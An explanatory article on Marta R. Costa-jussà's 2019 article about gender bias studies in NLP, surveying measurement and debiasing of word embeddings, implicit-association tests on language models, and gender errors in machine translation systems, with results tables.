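# Marta R. Costa-jussà's 2019 article on gender bias studies in natural language processing

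## The 2019 article and the question it asked

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate or produce human language. These systems show gender bias when they systematically treat or portray people unfairly based on their gender, for example when a translation program renders engineers as men and nurses as women. On 14 October 2019, Marta R. Costa-jussà, then a machine translation researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, published the article *An analysis of gender bias studies in natural language processing* in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

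The article is short, covering pages 495 and 496 of the journal's first volume, and is not a systematic survey. In her abstract, Costa-jussà states that artificial intelligence systems copy and amplify society's biases, and that people now widely acknowledge and study the problem. She asks whether current research on gender bias in NLP is "actually moving towards a resolution". This account relies on the abstract, the university's catalogue record and what later authors wrote about the article, because the full text was not available.

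Copying a bias from training text and amplifying it are different faults. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a literature review by Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that 80% of the secretaries in a model's training text are women. A model that classifies 80% of the secretaries in new text as women has copied the pattern, while one that classifies 90% as women has amplified it.

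In the article's abstract, Costa-jussà does not define "resolution". It could mean that researchers have methods that lower a measured bias, or that people who use translation and speech systems no longer encounter it, which progress on methods does not guarantee.

### Costa-jussà's own summary of the problem

According to the biography in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Virtual SORS* announcement, Costa-jussà received her doctorate from UPC in 2008, has worked mainly on machine translation, and has held posts in Paris, São Paulo, Singapore, Mexico and Edinburgh. She was one of four editors of the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (December 2020).

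On 29 June 2020 Costa-jussà gave an online seminar at the supercomputing centre. In its abstract, *Gender Bias and Natural Language Processing* (2020), she wrote that gender bias is clearly spread in NLP applications, "from stereotyped translations to poorer speech recognition for women than for men". She used the same summary for a webinar with almost the same title as the article. The European Commission announced the webinar on its page *Analysis of Gender Bias studies in Natural Language Processing*.

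Earlier evidence supported the remark about speech recognition. In *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, Tatman (2017) used videos in which speakers identify their own language background, and found the captions less accurate for women and for speakers from Scotland. Later measurements are less consistent. They mostly use the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or inserts, as a percentage of the words spoken.

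In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025), the small version of OpenAI's Whisper model had an error rate of 11.69% for women and 9.07% for men. The researchers then trained the model further on sets of recordings with different proportions of women. The gap was smallest, at 8.48% against 8.42%, when the recordings included no women, although neither gender had its lowest error rate with that set. Adding women's voices therefore does not necessarily close the gap.

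Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech recognition models on two English datasets and measured the gender gap by dividing the higher error rate by the lower one. On Common Voice, a collection of crowd-sourced recordings, the ratio never exceeded 1.12. On Fair-Speech, where all speakers read the same sentences, it reached 2.42 for one model. They suggest that the varied sentences in Common Voice mask differences in how the models handle the voices themselves. Because the ratio measures the size of a gap but not its direction, it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that women fare worse. It does show that the choice of test data can make a gender gap appear or nearly vanish.

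### What the systems learn from

NLP systems learn from large collections of text, and those collections have a history. Wikipedia is a common source. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, labelled text from it by the gender of the person under discussion and got about ten million masculine examples and one million feminine ones. The wording differed as well. For each gender they computed

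P(word | gender) / P(word)

which is the frequency of a word in biographies of that gender, divided by its frequency overall. A value above 1 means that the word is over-represented. Among the verbs with the highest values for men were "presiding" and "oversee"; for women the list included "cooking" and "kissing". A program that learns from patterns of words picks up these regularities along with grammar and vocabulary.

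Many NLP systems represent each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that occur near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. This is useful because a system can treat "physician" much like "doctor" without being told that the two are related. In the same way, an occupation that often appears near "she" can end up with numbers closer to those of feminine words.

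### How languages mark gender

Languages differ in how much they oblige a speaker to say about gender, and translation exposes the difference. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, follow earlier linguistic work in distinguishing three groups:

- **Genderless languages**, such as Finnish and Turkish, express gender only in a few basic pairs of words. Finnish has *sisko* for sister and *veli* for brother.
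- **Notional gender languages**, such as English and Danish, have such pairs and also gendered pronouns like "he" and "she".
- **Grammatical gender languages**, such as Spanish and Arabic, assign every noun to a class, and articles, adjectives and some other words must agree with it.

The English sentence "She is a good friend" marks gender once, in the pronoun. The Turkish equivalent, *O iyi bir arkadaş*, does not mark gender, so it can also mean "He is a good friend." Spanish marks gender in the pronoun, article, adjective and noun, as in *Ella es una buena amiga* for a woman and *Él es un buen amigo* for a man.

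A system translating into a language that marks gender more than the source does has to supply information that the source lacks. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a system translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian, whose pronouns carry no gender, and then back into English as "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego, 2020) gives an English-to-Spanish example in which a doctor speaks to a nurse and neither person's gender is indicated. The typical Spanish output has *el médico*, a male doctor, and *la enfermera*, a female nurse.

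The system has to choose a gender here, so translating a single doctor as masculine is not an error. The bias lies in the pattern of choices across many sentences, and in cases where the system overrides a gender given in the source.

### Two kinds of harm

Writers on the subject usually divide the consequences into representational and allocational harms, a distinction the researcher Kate Crawford drew in a 2017 lecture. Representational harm is damage to how a group is portrayed, for example when translations keep presenting doctors as men and nurses as women. Allocational harm arises when a system gives or withholds resources or opportunities. Savoldi and colleagues describe a woman who runs her own biography through a translation system and must spend extra time correcting masculine forms. They count this as allocational because the translation service is a resource, and she gets less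 out of it than a man would.

Allocational and representational harms can overlap. Sun and colleagues associate allocation with models that perform better for the majority gender, yet they list poorer recognition of women's voices under representation. Savoldi and colleagues' reasoning would make it allocational too. Both examples in Costa-jussà's seminar abstract can therefore involve both harms, and a study that measures only one will miss part of the problem.

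### The field in 2019

The article came out while research on gender bias in NLP was growing. In the main archive of NLP research, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, date the first paper on detecting gender bias to 2004. They see steady growth from 2015 and count 83 publications in 2019. Much of this work proposed some form of debiasing, which means changing data, embeddings or a model to reduce a measured bias.

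Sun and colleagues had just tried to organize this research, in a paper much longer than Costa-jussà's two-page article. They divided it into work on observing bias and work on mitigating it.

They describe three approaches to observing gender bias. The first adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The version for embeddings compares how strongly words are associated with each other. The second looks for a direction in the embedding space that separates words like "she" from words like "he", and checks how far a supposedly neutral word lies along it. In the third, researchers give a system two inputs that differ only in gender, such as "He went to the park" and "She went to the park", and check whether it performs differently on them.

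Sun and colleagues warn that averages can mislead in such comparisons. For example, a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to might be right 60% of the time for female pronouns and 20% for male ones with "secretary", and the reverse with "doctor". Its average accuracy would be 40% for both genders, so it would appear unbiased even though it follows the stereotype in each occupation.

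Methods for mitigating bias divide mainly into those that retrain the model and those that adjust a finished model, called inference methods. Retraining can deal with bias near its source but takes time and computing power. Inference methods take less of both and do not need the original training data, but they correct the model's representations or outputs only after training.

| Method | How it works | Retraining? | Known drawback |
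|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapping | Adds a copy of the training text with the genders exchanged | Yes | Doubles the data; can yield nonsense such as "he gave birth" |
| Gender tagging | Marks each sentence with the speaker's gender | Yes | Needs information about speakers that is costly to obtain |
| Bias fine-tuning | Trains first on less biased data from a related task | Yes | Did worse than gender-swapping in a test on abusive language |
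| Hard debiasing | Removes the gender component from the embeddings of neutral words | No | Words with similar biases still cluster together |
| Gender-neutral embeddings | Confines gender information to set positions in the list of numbers | Yes | Unclear whether it suits languages with grammatical gender |
| Constraining predictions | Holds the ratio of men to women in the output within limits | No | Depends heavily on the gender balance of the underlying data, as Stańczak and Augenstein note |
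| Adversarial learning | Trains the model so that a second network cannot recover gender | Yes | Often unstable, according to Stańczak and Augenstein |

Several of these methods worked in the tests their inventors chose. Gender-swapping, for instance, markedly narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in a pronoun task. But Sun and colleagues judged existing methods insufficient to debias whole systems for many applications. Most methods treated a single component, and nobody knew how the treated components would behave together. Researchers had tried most methods on only a few tasks, some methods risked worsening the model's performance, and hand-made word lists could introduce the biases of the people who wrote them. The field also had no agreed metrics or benchmarks, so it was hard to tell whether one method had improved on another.

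They also named two omissions. Almost all the work assumed two genders, and almost all of it concerned English. Methods developed for English can be hard to extend to other languages. Exchanging "he" for "she" is fairly easy in English, but in Spanish a program must also find and change every word that agrees with the noun. Of the work from that period, this review comes closest to answering Costa-jussà's question. Its guarded answer is that researchers could reduce particular measurements of bias, in English and in parts of systems.

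### What later authors took from the article

Costa-jussà's article has a modest place in the literature that followed. Stańczak and Augenstein's review of 304 papers does not list it. Savoldi and colleagues mention it when they explain why a comprehensive review of gender bias in machine translation was still missing. They describe the survey by Sun and colleagues as restricted to work within a single language, and Costa-jussà's article as "more limited in scope" than their own. This comment is about coverage, which is naturally limited in a two-page article, and not about her argument.

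Other citations are brief. Dinan and colleagues cite the article, with two other works, for the general point that gender affects the corpora, tasks, algorithms and systems of NLP. Costa-jussà uses it more specifically in the paper on speech translation, where she and her co-authors cite it for the claim that translations are biased mainly because developers train models on human-biased data. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) cites it similarly, for the claim that researchers have mainly attributed gender bias in NLP to data. It adds that data is not the only reason, then tests whether the design of a translation system matters when the training data stays the same.

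## How gender bias passes from text into word embeddings

Data may not be the only cause of gender bias, but it is the earliest, and some of its imbalances are easy to count. Developers often train translation systems on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches and their translations. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, matched its sentences to the people who spoke them. In the ten language pairs they studied, women had spoken 32% to 33% of the sentences. Savoldi and colleagues, who put the share at 30%, link it to the barriers that have kept women out of parliamentary seats.

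An imbalance between male and female speakers affects how often gendered word forms appear in a system's training data. If most of the speeches are by men, the masculine French *je suis heureux* ("I am happy") is likely to appear more often than the feminine *je suis heureuse*. Savoldi and colleagues warn that equal numbers of speakers would not guarantee fairer translations, because people also write about men and women differently. They cite a corpus search in which "doctor" appeared with a female label, as in "lady doctor", 155 times and with a male label 14 times.

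### From neighbouring words to distances

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", so counting only adjacent words would make "nurse" look like a masculine word. Word embeddings nevertheless place "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", because they draw on much more of the context in which a word appears.

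GloVe, a common method for making embeddings, counts which words occur together within a ten-word window across a large body of text. It then compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word. "Nurse" and "she" can end up with similar numbers without appearing side by side if they share enough other neighbours.

Word embeddings pick up stereotypes from the words that appear near each other in text. According to *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, words for women occur more often with words related to nursing, and words for men with words related to doctors. Many such patterns also appear in children's books and television shows.

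Each list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is wider than a right angle. For arrows of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists.

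### A test for stereotyped associations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, devised the embedding version of the timed word-sorting test, which psychologists call the Implicit Association Test. In their version, cosine takes the place of reaction time. The association of a word w with two sets of words, A and B, is

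s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

Suppose A contains male words and B contains female words. If "engineer" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the male words and 0.20 with the female words, its score is 0.10, which means it leans masculine.

A full test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words. The effect size is

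d = (mean s of the words in X − mean s of the words in Y) / standard deviation of s across all the words in X and Y

Since X and Y are the same size, d cannot exceed 2. To check whether a result could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues divided the target words into two equal sets in other ways and calculated the p-value, the proportion of these divisions that produced a larger difference than the one they had observed.

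They used a ready-made GloVe embedding of 840 billion words of web text and found all three gender stereotypes they looked for:

| Stereotype tested | Effect size in the embedding | p-value | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with arts | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

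Caliskan and colleagues stress that the two columns of effect sizes are not comparable, because the subjects of the embedding test are words, not people. Each set also had only eight words. But the result did not depend on one embedding. In an early draft of their paper (2016), a second embedding, made from Google News articles with a different method, also produced large and significant effects in every test.

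A more serious reservation is about the size of the effects. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. The three results are therefore more reliable as evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

Researchers have also long disputed what the human test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes two views. One is that the test detects personal attitudes that people will not or cannot express, and the other is that it detects regularities they have absorbed from their surroundings. An embedding's results fit the second view well, because an embedding has no attitudes and can only contain regularities.

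Some of those regularities are accurate. Caliskan and colleagues also compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. The embedding therefore followed the real distribution of jobs closely, but the correlation doesn't show whether it copied the pattern or amplified it, because doubling every association would leave the correlation unchanged. Even a true statistic about a workforce can still lead to unfair treatment if a system applies it to an individual. Caliskan and colleagues therefore call an association "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of culture known to lead to harm, and reserve "prejudiced" for actions based on it.

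### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues had meanwhile tried to remove the bias. They worked with an embedding of Google News articles made with word2vec, another common method. Simple arithmetic on the vectors solves analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to…", which it completes with "queen". It also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

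Their remedy, hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. **Find a gender direction, g.** A single pair of words is an unreliable guide, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and calculated the direction that accounted for most of the variation in the differences.
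2. **Neutralize.** For each word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along g, which is (w·g)g, and rescaled what remained to length 1. Here w·g is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in w and g.
3. **Equalize.** They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. "Babysit" then no longer leans towards the grandmother.

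The method requires deciding which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 using a dictionary, extended the list to 6,449 with a classifier, and treated all other words as neutral. Equalizing also discards real differences in meaning, such as the legal use of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation".

The debiasing worked by their measures. They generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten people to judge each one. At least half of the judges saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

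### A worked example

This invented example uses three numbers per word instead of 300 to simplify the arithmetic. Here g is (1, 0, 0), so the first number represents gender, with positive values masculine and negative values feminine. All vectors have length 1.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.48, 0.8, 0.36) | (0, 0.91, 0.41) |
| engineer | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

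For "nurse", w·g is −0.6. Subtracting −0.6 times g leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and dividing by its length of 0.8 gives (0, 1, 0). The same calculation also removes the gender component from the other two words.

The cosines between the words give a different picture:

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and receptionist | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| nurse and engineer | −0.36 | 0 |
| receptionist and engineer | 0 | 0.41 |

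After the subtraction, "nurse" and "receptionist" are almost as close as they were before, because most of their similarity came from the second number, which did not change. Someone who knows that "receptionist" was a feminine word before the subtraction can therefore still guess that "nurse" was one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recognized that there could be bias between two neutral words, and called it indirect bias. They measured it as the share of the pair's similarity that disappears when g is removed. This share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" in their embedding, but it is only about 2% for "nurse" and "receptionist" in the invented example. The measure counts only similarity along g. If texts mention nurses and receptionists in similar settings partly because writers expect both to be women, that part of the similarity can be in the other numbers, and the measure will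 miss it.

### Recovering the bias

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most pairs of words in real embeddings keep their old similarity after debiasing, so words that leaned toward the same gender stay close together. They examined both hard debiasing and the gender-neutral embeddings of Zhao and colleagues, which keep gender information separate from the rest.

One experiment used the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words, as measured by the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A program with no information about gender then split the words into two groups by similarity. Another experiment used the 5,000 most biased words. A classifier was trained on 1,000 of them to predict whether a word originally leaned masculine or feminine, then tested on the remaining 4,000. Guessing would be about 50% accurate in both experiments.

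Gonen and Goldberg also looked at each word's nearest neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They counted the masculine words among each word's neighbours and calculated how well this count matched the word's original bias.

| Experiment | Original | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
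|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by similarity | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbours, all words (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours, professions (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Finally, Gonen and Goldberg repeated the three gender tests of Caliskan and colleagues, using names in place of words such as "girl" and "brother". All three associations were still statistically significant in both debiased embeddings, although the one between gender and science or arts was only just significant after hard debiasing (p = 0.0467). They give p-values but not effect sizes for these tests, so we can't tell how much the associations had weakened.

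Some of the remaining similarity comes from related meanings rather than stereotype. The most feminine words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most masculine included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about motherhood or sport would stay together even in an embedding with no gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean masculine but are similar because both concern mathematics.

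The source of the similarity matters little, however, for the harm that Gonen and Goldberg had in mind. They describe a program that learns to rank job applicants from past decisions that favoured men. Even without data on applicants' gender, the program can learn to prefer some masculine-leaning words and extend the preference to others with similar embeddings. It could still do this with debiased embeddings, and a larger system built on them, such as a translator, could pick up bias in the same way. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure bias but does not determine it, and that debiasing methods aimed at it mostly hide the bias.

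### Embeddings that change with the sentence

By 2019 many researchers were moving to contextual embeddings, which a model computes anew for each sentence a word appears in. A word like "nurse" then has no fixed vector, and it was unclear whether the earlier findings would still hold. In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) applied the existing measures to ELMo. They chose it over BERT because ELMo produces one vector for a whole word, while BERT often splits words into pieces.

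Basta and colleagues had to adapt the measures. To find a gender direction, they picked random sentences containing a word such as "he" from a collection of news text, swapped that word for its counterpart, and compared the two vectors. To measure the bias of occupations, they excluded sentences that also contained a word gendered by definition, because that word could have added gender information to ELMo's vector for the occupation. To run Gonen and Goldberg's experiments, they chose one random sentence for each word and repeated the experiments ten times with different sentences.

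ELMo looked much less biased than the older embeddings on two measures. The average absolute cosine between occupations and the gender direction was 0.03, compared with 0.08 in the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Grouping words by similarity recovered the gender of 70.1% of them on average, compared with the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg found even after hard debiasing.

The other two measures gave the opposite result. The classifier still predicted a word's gender with 85.56% accuracy, only slightly below the 88.88% for hard-debiased embeddings. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and its neighbours was 0.89, higher than Gonen and Goldberg found either before or after debiasing.

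The two pairs of results are compatible, because grouping by similarity finds the most prominent division, while a classifier is trained to detect gender in particular. ELMo's vectors plausibly still contained gender but mixed it with a good deal of information about the sentence. The comparison is also rough, since the older embeddings came from different methods and different text. Basta and colleagues wrote that they could not clearly say whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce gender bias, though they saw more signs of a reduction. They advised testing future debiasing methods mainly on the classifier and the neighbours, where the bias had been most visible.

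### Hidden associations in later language models

Large language models brought a new complication, because developers train them to avoid openly prejudiced answers. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Bai and colleagues, introduced a word association test that gets around this. The model receives a shuffled list of career and family words and has to attach a name, such as Ben or Julia, to each one. The score is

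share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. Models that showed no bias on existing tests had stereotyped associations on this one.

Apsel and Jones gave the test to models from four companies, covering fifteen stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health. Without step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 0.488, so the associations had persisted. With reasoning, it fell to 0.299, almost entirely because of models from two of the companies. The score dropped from 0.589 to 0.181 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and from 0.413 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 0.130 for OpenAI's o3. Because the OpenAI scores come from two different models, reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The score barely changed for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3. The link between gender and career or family was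 among the stereotypes that reasoning reduced most.

Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for these words. It therefore does not seem to weaken learned associations in general, and its effect on stereotypes may depend on how each company has trained its models to handle them.

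Larger models are not necessarily less biased. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.40 for gender in a medical version of the test. Across all categories, DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. However, a model that attached names at random would average about 0, so a low score can reflect weak language skills rather than fairness.

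Some associations are subtler than those between jobs and names. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses collections of free associations, in which people or language models respond to a cue with whatever word comes up. On average, both people and models gave more feminine responses to more concrete cues and more masculine responses to more abstract ones. The teams that collected the responses were not studying gender.

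In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) come closest to the question raised in *Lipstick on a Pig*, which shares an author with their paper. They took 124 stereotyped items, mainly from the word lists of Caliskan and colleagues, and put each into a short scene. In some scenes a person engages with the item, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In others the person only encounters it, for example by walking past the store. The model then has to give the person's likely gender, which the scene doesn't reveal.

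Across nine models, the mere presence of a feminine item raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over feminine and masculine items, walking past an item had 73% as much effect as engaging with it. Eight of the nine models were fairly small and open, and the scenes were short and in English, so the figures may not hold for the largest systems or for longer texts. But most existing tests attach the stereotyped item to the person in question, so they would not detect an effect that comes from the surroundings.

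## How bias appears in translation systems and language models

The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she", so the sentences *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* describe a doctor and a nurse without indicating the gender of either. On 20 February 2025, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues ran these sentences through DeepL and Google Translate and got "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." (*A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, 2025).

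### Why a system picks a gender, and why it picks wrongly

A translation system writes one word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the words it has already written, and it normally chooses the most likely wording. If "he" has a probability of 70% before "is a doctor" and "she" has 30%, the system writes "he" every time, rather than in seven translations out of ten. A moderate imbalance in the training text therefore becomes a complete one in the output.

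English has the gender-neutral pronoun "they", while languages with grammatical gender offer fewer neutral options. Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation*, cite a case study in which Google Translate chose masculine forms far more often than would be expected from the actual share of men in the occupations.

Systems also make mistakes when the source specifies a gender. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to translate "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room" into Italian. It wrote *la governante*, a female housekeeper. To translate this correctly, a system has to link "he" to the housekeeper and make the earlier noun masculine. But "housekeeper" is associated with women in the training text, and here that association outweighed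 the pronoun.

Errors of this kind can affect men as well as women, but a second tendency, the masculine default, favors only masculine forms. Systems use these forms where the source gives no gender or gives a feminine one.

### Debiased embeddings in a translator

Costa-jussà's first remedy came from research on word embeddings. Most translation systems of the time were Transformers with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each source word into a contextual embedding. The decoder generates the translation, giving some source words more weight at each step, which researchers call attention. Both start from a table of ordinary word embeddings, which the system usually learns during training.

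In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) filled these tables in advance with ordinary GloVe embeddings, hard-debiased ones or gender-neutral ones. They tried each kind in the encoder, in the decoder and in both. They trained the English–Spanish systems on 16.6 million sentence pairs from the United Nations, the European Parliament, news and the web.

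They measured quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by counting how many of their words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation. The system scored 29.78 without ready-made embeddings. With embeddings in both halves, it scored 30.62 using ordinary GloVe and 30.74 using the gender-neutral version, so debiasing itself contributed about a tenth of a point. BLEU is also a poor measure of gender accuracy, because a wrong gender ending changes only a word or two in a sentence.

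They therefore wrote a separate test of about 1,000 sentences, such as "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." Spanish uses *amigo* for a male friend and *amiga* for a female friend, and "her" shows that *amiga* is correct here. Other versions replace "her" with "him", "John" or "Mary". Every system handled "him" and "John" almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage of "her" and "Mary" sentences with the correct *amiga*. The system without ready-made embeddings scored 99.8% for "her" and 69.5% for "Mary".

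| Embeddings | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 2.6 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 4.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 100.0 / 99.5 | 12.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 100.0 / 7.7 | 97.2 / 51.8 | 99.6 / 56.4 |

In the best case, using hard-debiased embeddings in both the encoder and the decoder raised the score for "Mary" from 69.5% to 100%. But ordinary embeddings reached 90%, and the gender-neutral ones, which had the best BLEU score, did worse than using no pre-trained embeddings. Moving the same embeddings from one half of the system to the other could change a score from 100% to 12%. Because placement made such a large difference, it is hard to credit debiasing with the good results.

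The percentages also cover only the translation of "friend". For a sentence about a refrigeration mechanic, most systems produced *mi amiga trabaja como mecánico*, with a female friend and a masculine job title. Only the system with gender-neutral embeddings in both halves produced *mecánica*.

*The Impact of Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) returned to the idea with harder sentences from WinoMT, a 2019 test set that most later studies use. It has 3,888 English sentences, each with two people and a pronoun that shows the gender of one of them, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." A program checks the gender of the translated occupation. A system that always chose the masculine would score about 47%, the share of sentences that refer to a man. The pronoun fits the stereotype of the occupation in 1,584 sentences and contradicts it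 in another 1,584.

On sentences that contradict the stereotype, debiasing an existing system raised accuracy from 57.7% to 61.9% in German and from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. A likely reason is that translation systems split many words into pieces. Debiasing worked best on occupation words that the system keeps whole, which made up 83% of occupation words for German and 59% for Russian. When the researchers debiased every piece in the vocabulary, the translations were garbled. A manual check of one version of the system found that debiasing had changed 184 of the 1,584 translations, and only 32% of those changes corrected the gender.

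### Balanced training data

The next remedy changed the training text rather than the embeddings. Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, first trained an English–Spanish system on two million sentence pairs from Europarl. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller, chosen set of text, in this case from Wikipedia biographies. The biographies yielded about 27,000 sentences about women and 47,000 about men, so they discarded sentences about men until the numbers were equal.

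A system can forget much of what it knew when its new training text is very different. To prevent this, Costa-jussà and de Jorge also tried mixing Europarl sentences back in. Translation quality did not suffer; most of the fine-tuned systems had higher BLEU scores than either system without fine-tuning. These are their accuracies on WinoMT:

| Training | All sentences | Fits stereotype | Contradicts stereotype |
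|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl only | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Europarl and biographies together from the start | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and 40% of Europarl | 49.0% | 59.0% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and all of Europarl | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

Fine-tuning on all the data added almost 13 points in cases where the pronoun fits the stereotype, but only 0.2 where it contradicts it. The system had become better at writing feminine forms, but mainly for occupations people already associate with women.

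This is expected, because women and men can appear in equal numbers of sentences without appearing in the same jobs. Costa-jussà and de Jorge recognized the problem and suggested gender-swapping as the next step, since it would give both genders the same occupations.

### One encoder or several

Both of those remedies treat bias as something that comes in with the data. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, also from 2020, Costa-jussà and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the design. A shared system has one encoder and one decoder for all its languages. A language-specific system has a separate encoder and decoder for each language. They trained both kinds on English, German, Spanish and French, then trained new versions with English–Russian sentences added. The WinoMT accuracies for translation from English are from the versions with Russian, next to ordinary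 systems that handle a single language pair:

| Into | Single pair | Shared | Language-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.10% | 51.65% | 65.48% |
| Spanish | 46.00% | 44.78% | 57.90% |
| French | 42.18% | 43.67% | 49.10% |
| Russian | 35.50% | 35.44% | 32.07% |

The two multilingual designs were much closer without Russian, with a gap of 2.4 points in German instead of 13.8. Adding Russian, the fifth language, made the shared system less accurate in German, Spanish and French, and the language-specific system more accurate in all three.

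To find out why, Costa-jussà and colleagues examined the encoder's vectors for the word "the" before an occupation. "The" has no gender of its own, so any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence, which in WinoMT means the pronoun. They trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from these vectors. The classifier did better with the language-specific encoders, which evidently passed more information about the pronoun's gender to the other words.

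This reverses Basta and colleagues' interpretation of the same kind of test, in which they took gender information in the vector of a neutral occupation as a sign of bias. In translation, the decoder needs that information if the pronoun has supplied it. Without it, the system has to rely mostly on associations it learned in training.

The second difference was in attention. When the decoder chose between the German articles *der* and *die*, the shared system concentrated on a few source words, while the language-specific one spread its attention more widely and so took in more of the context. After Russian was added, the shared system relied even more on the English "the", whose vector contained little gender information in that system. Together, these findings give a plausible mechanism for the better accuracy, but they show only a correlation.

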